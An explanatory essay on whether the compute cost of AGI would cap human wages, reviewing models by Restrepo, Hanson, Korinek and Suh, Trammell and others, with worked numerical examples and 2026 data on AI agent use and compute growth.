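# Compute cost as a ceiling on human wages after AGI

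## Why the cost of AI labor would cap wages

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every kind of work people do, including any new kinds that arise, using robots for physical work. No such system exists yet. Running AI requires paying for compute, meaning computing capacity and the energy to power it. If AI could do a person's job, an employer would have no reason to pay the person more than the compute for the same job would cost, so that cost would cap the person's wage.

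The ceiling might be far above today's wages or far below them, and it might move. Understanding what the argument does establish starts with how economists think wages are set.

### Wages, the labor share and income

In a competitive market, the wage for a kind of work equals its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of that labor. If a bakery pays $25 an hour and one more baker would add $30 an hour to its earnings, after flour and other non-wage costs, the owner gains by hiring. Each further baker adds less than the last because they all share the same ovens, so the owner stops hiring when the next one would add just $25. If the owner tried to pay $20 to bakers who each add $25, a rival could offer them $22 and still profit, another could offer $24, and the bidding would end at $25. In real labor markets, an employer with few rivals can pay less than the marginal product,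 and a union or a minimum wage can push pay above the competitive level. Still, models of wages after AGI usually start by assuming competition.

The money wage matters less to a worker than the real wage, which is what an hour's pay can buy. If pay halves while prices fall to a quarter of their previous level, an hour's pay buys twice as much.

The labor share, the fraction of an economy's total income paid as wages, can fall while wages rise. Suppose an economy produces $100 per hour of human work and pays 60% of it as wages, so the average hourly wage is $60. If AI raises production to $1,000 per hour of human work and the labor share drops to 12%, the average wage rises to $120. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with AGI in which the labor share goes to zero as compute expands, but wages do not. They approach the opportunity cost of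 the compute that could reproduce the worker's output, which is the value of that compute in its best alternative use.

People receive income from rent, interest, dividends and government payments as well as wages, so a shareholder in a chip maker could grow richer while the market for their own work collapsed.

### The argument in premises

The ceiling follows from four premises:

1. AI can do the job to the standard the employer wants.
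2. The employer may use it: no law, contract or professional rule reserves the job for a person.
3. Employers choose the cheaper of two ways to get the same work done.
4. Enough compute is for sale, at the going price, to compete for the job.

Suppose all four conditions hold and a worker's wage is higher than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Employers switch to AI, and people who want to keep the work have to accept lower pay, until the wage no longer exceeds that cost. The hourly wage therefore cannot stay above the amount of compute needed for an hour's work multiplied by the price of compute.

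Suppose an hour of a clerk's work takes AI 2 chip-hours (one chip running for two hours, or two chips for one), and a chip-hour costs $3. The ceiling on the clerk's wage is then $6 an hour, and an employer would use AI instead of a clerk who asked for $8. If the clerk's work adds only $4 an hour to the employer's earnings, the wage is $4, because below the ceiling wages still equal marginal product. For physical work the employer must also pay for a robot, which raises the ceiling, but the same reasoning applies.

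Different jobs have different ceilings. In conference slides on the same paper, Restrepo writes the total amount of each kind of work as the labor people supply plus the amount compute produces. The amount compute produces is the compute assigned to that work divided by α, the compute needed for one unit of it. The ceiling for each kind of work is therefore its own α times the price of compute. Bookkeeping and surgery may have very different values of α. A person who can do both will take whichever pays more, so the higher of the two ceilings limits that person's earnings.

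The first two premises can fail for particular jobs. A court may insist on a human judge, and a concert audience may want a human pianist, in which case even a flawless machine performance is a different product. The ceiling doesn't apply directly to such jobs, but it may still affect their pay. People displaced by AI elsewhere will look for work in these jobs, and unless something limits entry, they will push pay down.

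The largest difficulty is in the fourth premise. The clerk's $6 ceiling assumes that a chip-hour costs $3, but AGI would change that price. Once a chip-hour can do any kind of work, every business with valuable work to do will bid for it. If a drug company can earn $20 from a chip-hour, nobody will sell one for $3 to replace a clerk. The price would rise to $20 and the clerk's ceiling to $40. AI could also lower the price by designing, building and operating chip factories. If the price fell to 30 cents, the ceiling would be 60 cents. Better software might also reduce the computing needed to replace the clerk from 2 chip-hours to half a chip-hour. The premises don't establish which of these forces is stronger, and the dispute over comparative advantage is largely about the price of compute.

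### Capped, falling, or too low to live on

People who discuss the ceiling often conflate three claims: that AGI would cap wages, that it would lower them, and that it would push them below subsistence, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Each claim requires more assumptions than the one before it.

The four premises are enough to establish a cap on wages. But a cap of $200 an hour would not affect someone who earns $30 an hour, whose pay could rise for years before it came near the cap. The cap can also rise if the price of compute rises faster than the compute requirement falls.

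Real wages fall only if the ceiling drops below what workers earned before, after adjusting for prices. Suppose a clerk earned $30 an hour before AGI and earns $6 after. If prices haven't changed, the clerk's real wage has fallen by four fifths. If AI has cut the prices of what the clerk buys to a tenth of their earlier level, $6 now buys what $60 once did, and the real wage has doubled. To predict that wages will fall, economists therefore need to explain how the cost of replacing a worker changes relative to the cost of the things workers buy. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, among others, have built economic models to do this.

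Wages could fall a long way without reaching subsistence level. A surgeon's pay could fall by 80% and still cover food and rent several times over. A clerk who works 2,000 hours a year at $6 an hour earns $12,000, and whether a person can live on that depends on what food, housing and energy cost after AGI. Data centers also need land and energy, so those prices need not fall with the price of software. The researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that AGI could push wages down to subsistence level. That claim concerns only pay for work, so someone with savings or a public pension might live comfortably even in an economy where no wage could support a person.

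### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

All three claims appear in a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* addresses why new machines seemed mostly to have raised the demand for skilled labor, even though economists had known since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace workers outright could have dramatic effects on wages. Hanson argued that a machine competes with the person whose job it can do but makes people in all the other jobs more valuable, because each job done well raises the value of doing the rest well. Wages rise while machines do few jobs because the benefit to other workers is larger than the effect of competition, but this can reverse once machines can do most jobs.

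In the simplest version of the model, machines that can fully replace people are on sale from the start but are too expensive for anyone to buy. Wages rise with output per person, while computer prices fall. Investors begin buying machines once the wage a machine could earn matches the yearly cost of owning it. That cost is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which machine prices are falling, since a machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. From then on, the human wage equals this cost, because people and machines are perfect substitutes in the model.

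Suppose a machine that does one person's work costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Owning the machine then costs roughly $4,000 a year in interest and lost value, so that is what a person can earn for the same work. Two years later, the machine costs $5,000 and the yearly wage is about $2,000.

Hanson concluded that wages would follow computer prices down unless interest rates rose very rapidly, and that wages "might well fall below human subsistence levels" if machines could be kept running for less than people need to live on. People who kept a constant fraction of the capital could still see their incomes soar, because the economy would grow much faster. With parameter values that Hanson called conservative, and computer prices halving every two years, the model economy's growth rises from 4.3% to 45%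 a year once machines replace labor. Hanson also found that wages would keep rising with the economy, even after machines took the other jobs, if people valued being served by a human for its own sake and spent a steady share of output on such services.

Hanson derived the ceiling from how investors compare different uses of their money, and that derivation is solid given the assumptions. His conclusion that wages would fall has weaker support. In his main model, Hanson assumes that computer prices keep falling at their historical pace regardless of demand, and that manufacturers can produce any quantity at once. Even a sudden demand for enough machines to fill every job in the world cannot raise their price, so the model leaves out the bidding that raised the clerk's ceiling from $6 to $40.

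### The premises in late 2026

AI cannot yet do every kind of work, so there is no general ceiling on wages today. AI developers have begun to measure how close it has come in some of their own jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news summary of the report. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

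Those success rates cover only tasks that somebody chose to hand over, and a job includes much else. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Where a person has to steer and check the work, that person's pay is part of the cost of using AI, so a wage cannot yet be compared with the cost of compute alone.

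OpenAI also put the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. This figure measures researchers' use of AI, whereas the ceiling on their wages depends on how much AI it would take to replace them. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months, in line with the monthly doubling that Emberson found for researchers' use as a whole in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median rose because researchers found more for the agents to do, and surely not because replacing a researcher became four times as expensive.

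Much of the work this money buys also adds to a researcher's own work rather than replacing it. The Rundown AI reported that by October the agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though an hour of an agent's running time may yield more or less than an hour of a person's. The $2,400 is also based on list prices, which outside customers pay and OpenAI does not. OpenAI's real cost is the value of whatever else it could have done with the same chips. Agents alone cannot yet do a researcher's whole job at any level of spending, so there is not yet a figure for the ceiling.

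A survey in the same report comes closer to comparing people with machines. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The answers suggest that the agents are worth a great deal to the colleagues who would remain, but the trade was hypothetical, and the survey did not measure what it would cost to replace the people who left.

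The remaining premise is that there is enough compute to go round, and the capacity to run AI agents is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, which lowers the compute requirement used to calculate the wage ceiling. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected from memory-chip shipments that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States.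 However, an hour of agent work does not necessarily replace an hour of human work, and how much compute AGI would need for the hardest jobs is unknown.

Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Yet according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. These findings are compatible because the cost of a fixed piece of AI work is the amount of compute it requires times the price of compute. Better chips and software have been reducing the amount required, while a shortage would raise the price.

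## Comparative advantage and the price of compute

The most hopeful argument about wages after AGI depends on compute staying scarce. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at every task. He reasoned that compute might be too valuable elsewhere to spend on work that people can do.

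### Why an employer might still choose the person

Smith starts from a textbook example. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still has the secretary type his letters, because typing them himself would take time away from deals. Although the secretary types more slowly, he has a comparative advantage in typing, which means he can do it at a lower opportunity cost.

Smith then applies the venture capitalist example to AI. Suppose AI can use a gigaflop of compute to produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, and a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it on the patient would waste $1,000. So the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

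The doctor's pay still has a ceiling. If the AI's appointment is worth five of hers, matching one of hers takes a fifth of a gigaflop, which could earn $400 in engineering. A clinic would switch to AI if she charged more than $400. Her hour produces only $200, so the ceiling doesn't yet affect her pay.

Smith expects doctors' pay to rise as AI makes society richer. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would happily spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. But if the compute for an equally good appointment costs $400, competition will hold the doctor's fee to $400, however rich her patients are. Their spending can raise the fee above $400 only if it raises the price of compute.

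The argument also needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, which Smith calls a producer-specific constraint. The venture capitalist's time is one, because doing without the secretary wouldn't create more of it. Compute can be another, because human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too and AI's owners might outbid them for it. Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something specific to chipmaking must be holding compute back.

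In the repost, Smith explained that his 2024 essay had called good jobs possible, though many readers took it as a promise. His condition was that some constraint limits the total amount of AI but does not apply to people. He named limits on compute and legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centers may use, and he favors some legal restriction of this kind. High wages would then depend partly on what governments decide.

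Smith also makes the bolder claim that no amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that as AI produces more, people have more money to spend and bid more for AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of compute rises without limit. Testing this argument requires a model of the whole economy.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, who disclosed that he has served on the AI developer Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, includes the same opportunity cost in the ceiling on wages. In his model, every kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute, and the total supply of compute grows without bound. Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

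Restrepo divides work into two classes. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also does. He suggests that bottlenecks may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without bound while both quantities stay bounded. He suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

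In the long run, someone who works alongside AI earns the full ceiling, which is the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute AI would need for that person's most compute-intensive task.

### An example with two tasks

This example uses Restrepo's equations with invented numbers. Output is the square root of the product of X1 and X2, the amounts done of two tasks, and both tasks are bottlenecks. AI needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of task 1 and 4 units to do a unit of task 2. There are 10 workers, each able to do one unit of either task. Without AI, five people do each task, output is 5, and the real wage, measured in units of output, is 0.5.

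| Units of compute | Output | Price of compute | Ceiling | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 160 | 50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 960 | 250 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 4% |

With 10 units of compute, AI does task 1, people do task 2, and the wage is well below the ceiling. As compute expands, AI does more of task 1, which makes task 2 more valuable and raises the wage. The price of compute also falls, which lowers the ceiling. The wage and the ceiling meet at 1 when compute reaches 40 units.

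Beyond that point, AI does some of task 2 as well. Each worker on task 2 is then worth 4 units of compute, so ten workers and Q units of compute are equivalent to Q + 40 units of compute. Output is highest when half of that total goes to each task, which gives (Q + 40)/2 units of task 1 and (Q + 40)/8 units of task 2. Output is the square root of their product, or (Q + 40)/4. One more unit of compute therefore adds 0.25 to output, and one more worker adds four times as much.

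Output is higher when AI does both tasks, even though its comparative advantage is in task 1. With 960 units of compute, leaving task 2 entirely to people would yield 960 units of task 1, only 10 of task 2, and an output of about 98. If AI uses some of that compute to do 115 units of task 2, output rises to 250. This is why AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work in Restrepo's model, because an economy that kept expanding only some bottlenecks would waste most of its compute. People still work where their comparative advantage lies. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's theory never required both trading partners to specialize completely, and a partner with enough resources will produce both goods and set their relative price.

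The table supports half of Smith's bolder claim. The opportunity cost of compute stays above zero even when compute is abundant, but it doesn't keep rising. Between 40 and 960 units, output grows more than twelvefold while the price of compute stays at 0.25, because the added supply matches the added demand.

Total wages stay at 10 while output grows with compute, so the labor share falls toward zero even though no one's pay is cut. To suggest how far the share could fall, Restrepo compares brains with computers. At the top of the range he cites, a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for ten billion people, whereas computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. A brain's speed is a poor estimate of how much compute AI needs to do a job, but the gap is so wide that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

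### What cheaper AI does to the wage

Suppose better software halves both compute requirements, to 0.5 and 2. Replacing a worker on task 2 now takes half as much compute. But each unit of compute also produces twice as much, so its price doubles to 0.5 and the wage stays at 1.

If only task 2 gets easier for AI, and its requirement drops from 4 to 1, the price of compute again doubles to 0.5. But a worker now saves only 1 unit of compute, so the wage falls to 0.5. If only task 1's requirement fell, from 1 to a quarter, the wage would rise to 2. Once compute is plentiful, the wage in this economy is half the square root of the ratio of the larger requirement to the smaller. The wage therefore depends on how uneven AI's abilities are, and it doesn't change when both requirements fall by the same proportion. When the two requirements are equal, people have no comparative advantage in either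 task and earn what they would have earned without AI.

Cheaper AI does not by itself lower the ceiling on wages. Neither do cheaper chips, as long as returns are constant, because the price of compute in this model is what a unit of compute earns, regardless of what the hardware costs to build. Hanson tied wages to the falling price of computers but allowed an exception if interest rates rose very rapidly. Constant returns produce that exception, since a chip that costs half as much and earns the same amount yields twice the return.

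### Supplementary work and total wages

People may keep doing supplementary work, but it pays less than the ceiling. In a town with so many potters that one more pot is worth less than the compute needed to make it, nobody will automate pottery, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. The potters' wage is correspondingly low. If pots became valuable enough to lift that wage to the ceiling, using AI would become worthwhile. Supplementary work could provide stable jobs, but Restrepo doesn't expect its wages to rise.

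Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as in an economy without compute. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving 1% of the workforce, with a representative mix of skills, into a zone without AI. Under constant returns, these workers would produce 1% of the old economy's output, all of which went to wages. Output elsewhere would fall by the amount of their current wages, which equal their marginal product. A competitive economy already allocates workers so that no move can raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

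The proof applies to workers as a group, so some workers could still end up worse off. If the supply of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly through the transition. If AI's abilities are the limit, a skill can command a large premium until AI masters the last task that requires that skill, and then the wage drops at once.

Comparing full automation with an economy that has no compute also makes it look favorable to workers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. The two-task economy shows how they might not. If it has 960 units of compute but AI can do only task 1, people are the only source of task 2, and each earns about 4.9. Once AI can do task 2 as well, the wage drops to 1, which is still double the 0.5 people earn in the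 economy without compute.

If AI never learned task 2, workers would keep half of all income however much compute the economy had. Bara (2025) proves a similar result in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* for an economy in which some essential physical work remains impossible to automate. That assumption rules out AGI, so the result doesn't refute Restrepo, but it shows how much the vanishing labor share depends on AI doing every kind of bottleneck work.

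Thompson and colleagues also doubt that returns to scale would stay constant, because scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do, and because people's demand shifts toward services such as health care and education as they get richer. The objection about materials matters more for wages. If other inputs run short as compute expands, each unit of compute earns less, which lowers the ceiling on wages.

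Their other main concern is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. They cite figures showing that the yearly increase in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and cover general-purpose processors, whereas the capacity to run AI agents has recently been growing several-fold a year. Still, if compute stopped growing early, the economy might never reach the point where the ceiling binds. With 20 units of compute in the two-task economy, people would do all of task 2 and earn about 0.7, below the ceiling of about 1.4.

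### How much comparative advantage guarantees

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that people would have a comparative advantage in something but argues that this would not protect their pay. The principle shows that both sides gain when they specialize and trade, but not how much they gain. Barnett notes that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, and a person can have a comparative advantage in work that pays too little to buy food.

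Barnett is right about the principle, and Restrepo's proof shows what would have to be added to it, namely that people can always withdraw and produce for themselves. They will then never accept less than they could make alone, which sets a floor of 0.5 in the two-task economy. But they can withdraw only if they keep everything that production requires. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if a zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for other finite resources, such as land.

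A different problem is that in some jobs, no amount of lower-quality work can replace better work. Smith's doctor keeps her job although the AI is five times better, because her hour still has some value, and Restrepo likewise adds human and AI work together as if enough of one could always replace the other. But ten mediocre surgeons do not add up to one excellent surgeon, and a hospital might refuse to let them operate at any wage. People shut out of these jobs would have to move to work where mistakes do less harm, and comparative advantage would apply only to the jobs that were left.

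*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a post co-written by Seyed Hosseini, argues that comparative advantage keeps people in work only if the gains from hiring them exceed the cost of integrating them. It gives the example of chimpanzees, which nobody employs because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. People can follow instructions, so they meet this condition much more easily.

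The compute used to supervise workers could still matter more as AI improves. Suppose that directing and checking each worker in the two-task economy takes 1 unit of compute. A worker on task 2 then saves a net 3 units, and the wage is 0.75. If both of AI's compute requirements halve, the worker saves only 1 unit and the price of compute rises to 0.5, so the wage falls to 0.5. If they halve again, the worker saves nothing. A general improvement in AI leaves wages unchanged only if the compute needed to work with people shrinks at the same rate. Better AI may well reduce the compute that supervision takes, but people will still read and talk at the same speed.

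The blogger Steve Newman questioned whether compute would stay scarce. In a March 2024 email exchange with Smith, published as Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman accepted that compute is limited at any given moment. But he asked why, over a longer period, an economy focused on growth would use resources to feed and house workers when it could use them to build more chip factories. Smith replied that this depends on technology, and that comparative advantage works only if something prevents people from turning all the available energy into compute. He suggested that if there is no natural limit, governments could limit the electricity that data centers use.

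Smith and Newman largely came to agree that people should have plenty of work if a natural or legal constraint limits the number of AIs, and that they will not need the work if governments share out the wealth. Without either, a large part of the population could become very poor, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman told Smith that he did not expect a serious natural limit.

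## When full automation lowers wages

Wages after AGI could be higher than in an economy without compute but lower than they are today. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition from partial to full automation. In their model, automation raises wages at first but can later make them collapse, sometimes well before machines can do everything.

### Scarce labor and abundant labor

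Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks and rank them by the compute a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, the frontier of automation moves up this ranking. People can do every task, but capital (produced equipment such as chips, robots and buildings) can do only those below the frontier. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back total output.

While machines can do few tasks, labor is scarce. People do only what machines can't, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Once machines can do enough tasks, the remaining ones no longer require everyone, and some people return to tasks that machines also do. A worker on those tasks adds as much as a unit of capital, so both earn the same. By then the wage has fallen well below its peak.

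The paper's numerical example has 4.6 units of capital, 1 unit of labor and a productivity level, A, of 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is also 0.5. An elasticity of zero would mean tasks had to grow in fixed proportions, and an infinite elasticity would mean they could replace each other at a fixed rate. The economy starts with 60.8% of tasks automated, which gives a labor share of 66%, roughly that of a modern economy.

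The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas, with capital held at 4.6. If s is the share of tasks that machines can do, output is 0.5 / (s²/4.6 + (1 − s)²), and the wage is 2 × output² × (1 − s)². These expressions hold until s reaches 4.6/5.6, or about 82%, where the wage equals the return on capital.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
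| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 60.8% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

At the start, each automated task has about three times as much capital as each human task has labor. Automating another task therefore raises output, partly because the workers it frees can move to the remaining human tasks. But as those tasks become more crowded, each extra worker adds less. From 58% automation onward, this crowding lowers the wage more than the gain in output raises it. Between the starting point and 82%, output rises by 31% while the wage falls by 64%. Beyond 82%, further automation changes neither, because each automated task already has as little capital as each human task has labor.

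### The race with investment

Capital would rise above 4.6, because automation makes it more profitable, which encourages investment. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks. With 4.6 units of capital, the wage is 0.50. If investors keep building until a unit of capital earns only 0.14, the least that savers in the model will accept, the same formulas give about 89 units of capital and a wage of 13.7. The wage rises because the few tasks that still need people become extremely valuable when machines are plentiful everywhere else. Once machines can do every task, no such tasks remain, and the wage drops to 0.50 however much capital there is.

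The outcome therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. When almost everything is automated, a unit of capital yields 0.50 a year, and savers in the model reinvest enough of this to make the capital stock grow by 18% a year. Wages collapse if AI takes over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because workers then crowd into the tasks that are left faster than capital accumulates. Below 9%, faster automation increases wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth.

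This threshold assumes a lot of saving. By the paper's formulas, people end up investing 56% of output. If they kept investing only the roughly 22% that maintains the capital stock at the start, the threshold would fall below 1% a year. The model shows clearly that investment can protect wages, but the 18% figure is a poor guide to how much automation a real economy could absorb.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

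- **Business as usual.** AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year, with wages rising roughly in step.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before AI has mastered the last task. Output growth eventually settles at 18% a year, while the wage stays at 0.50.
- **AGI in five years.** The collapse comes after about three years.
- **A bout of automation.** AI quickly takes over a large fraction of tasks, but an endless supply of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investors have built enough capital to make labor scarce again.

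The simulations don't account for AI making people better at the tasks they keep. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) does. In its model, labor income disappears near full automation only if, over the whole period, the set of tasks left to people shrinks faster than better tools and growing capital raise the value of human work on those tasks. Average pay in the remaining jobs can rise while total labor income falls, because there are fewer of those jobs.

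### Chips, research and jobs kept for people

Korinek and Suh's main model assumes that any capital can do any automated task, although in reality some capital, such as a warehouse, cannot run an AI system. In one extension, AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks before anyone has built the chips to run it, so people keep doing them. Wages fall as the chips arrive and displace people. Once there are enough chips to do all of those tasks, adding more chips raises wages in the remaining work. A shortage of compute can delay a fall in wages, but investors will end the shortage if chips earn unusually high returns.

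In another extension, machines automate research as well as production. The wage then rises above 0.50, because research raises A, the productivity level to which the wage had fallen. With enough automation, output and wages both grow at an accelerating rate. This result assumes that research makes people as well as machines more productive, since A multiplies the work of both. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) argue that once machines no longer need people, developers will usually gain more by improving only the machines. Under constant returns to scale, such improvements have no effect on the wages of people whom machines can perfectly replace.

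Societies might also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. A government could use such limits to prevent wages from collapsing. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would not restrict automation until year 14, then would limit it to 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would grow by 18% a year in the long run. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what full automation could have produced.

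Restrepo doubts that the human touch would keep people in such work, because enough compute might make up for its absence. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a person. In his model, such work needs a lot of compute, so its wages still have a ceiling, though a high one.

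That is persuasive where people want a result, such as a cure, but less so where they want a human to do the work, as they may in sport or religious services. Trammell and Korinek observe that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after motor vehicles and motorboats arrived, and they add that economic theory cannot predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth.

### Is the post-AGI wage really 0.50?

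In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell objected that Korinek and Suh's figure for the wage after AGI depends on an arbitrary choice of formula for how capital and labor combine. Present-day data come from production that requires both. Many formulas fit those data equally well but imply different wages once capital can replace labor completely.

He and Korinek repeat the objection in their paper and show how this happens. Suppose one number in the formula sets the weight on labor and another sets each worker's productivity. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both leaves output unchanged because the two changes cancel out. When capital and labor become perfect substitutes, the formula multiplies the two numbers together, so doubling both makes the wage four times as high. A post-AGI wage of 0.50 would become 2.00, more than the 1.40 people earned at the start.

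Korinek and Suh's model assumes that one unit of capital does exactly the work of one person in every automated task. Trammell and Korinek still regard the initial rise in wages as robust and consider it important that wages might fall later. But the calibration cannot establish that wages would end up lower than they are now.

A similar problem weakens a more optimistic estimate from Autor and Kausik (2026). In *Resolving the automation paradox*, they prove that under constant returns, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual labor share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise average wages. They find that a 1% fall in the US labor share would raise wages by about 2.4%. Korinek and Suh's economy, by contrast, starts with a labor share of 66%, slightly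 below the 71% that would maximize wages.

Autor and Kausik's estimate depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so it changes with the units used to count capital. In the simplest case of their formula, with an elasticity of one, a labor share of 60% and $200 of capital per hour worked, a lower labor share raises wages if capital is counted in dollars but lowers them if it is counted in thousands of dollars. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes the estimates weak evidence about which side of the peak these countries are on.

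### How closely machines replace people

Trammell also asks what would happen to wages in the long run if capital became abundant and returns to scale were constant. The answer depends largely on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or only close ones. In one of his examples, output is (√M + √L)², where M is the effective quantity of machines and L that of labor. Machines can produce everything without people, but they don't fully duplicate what people add. With 1 unit of labor and 100 of machines, output is 121 and the wage is 11. Increasing machines to 10,000 units raises output to 10,201 and the wage to 101, about nine times as high, even though the labor share falls from 9% to 1%.

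If machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, each worker adds the same amount however many machines there are, so the wage stagnates. Trammell compares this to population growth. When a country's population doubles, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the newcomers. Robots are like newcomers with the same skills as everyone else. Where wages settle depends on how much capital a robot takes to build. If robots are expensive compared with the tools people use, investors put more of their capital into tools, and wages can end up higher than before.

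These results apply to labor as a whole. Someone whose skills machines match exactly may gain nothing while other people's pay rises sharply. The results also assume constant returns to scale. If scarce land or minerals cause decreasing returns, machines that substitute perfectly for labor lower wages.

Wages can also fall temporarily while other capital catches up with AI. Edhan and Hellman calculate that if AI labor expands while buildings and conventional machinery stay fixed, human labor income falls only if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is greater than 1 divided by the share of income going to that other capital. If that share is one third, the elasticity has to exceed 3. AI that is a good but imperfect substitute for people could therefore raise their wages even before other investment catches up, while a perfect substitute would lower them.

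### When capital moves from workers to robots

Even with constant returns and unlimited investment, wages can fall if capital has a better use than equipping workers. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can produce goods in two ways. Robots can make them alone, and each unit of capital then produces A units of output. People can also make them with tools, and output is then the quantity of tools raised to the power α, multiplied by effective labor raised to the power 1 − α. Effective labor is the number of workers times their productivity, B.

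Investors divide capital between robots and tools until the last unit earns the same in both. When robots improve, tools have to earn more to be worth buying, and they earn more only if each worker has fewer of them.

Suppose α is one third, B is 1, and a unit of capital invested in robots yields 1/12 a year, or about 8%. Investors then provide 8 units of tools per worker, and the wage is 1.33. If robots become four times as productive, investors cut back to 1 unit of tools per worker, and the wage halves to 0.67. With 100 units of capital per worker, output per worker still rises from about 9.7 to 34. Extra saving would not help workers, because all the additional capital would go into robots.

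Wages rise only if B grows faster than α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. With α at one third, worker productivity has to grow more than half as fast as robot productivity. In the example, B would have to double to keep the wage at 1.33. Worker productivity could easily grow too slowly if developers put most of their effort into robots.

### Why Restrepo reaches a different result

These falls are compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages are at least as high as in an economy without compute, because the two results use different baselines. In Restrepo's baseline, people have no compute, so a group that withdrew from the AI economy could recreate the old one with its labor alone. Korinek and Suh begin with capital that has already raised the wage to 1.40. Without any automation, the wage in their economy would be 0.50, the same as after AGI. Workers therefore lose the gain that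 capital had given them, but their wages do not fall below Restrepo's minimum.

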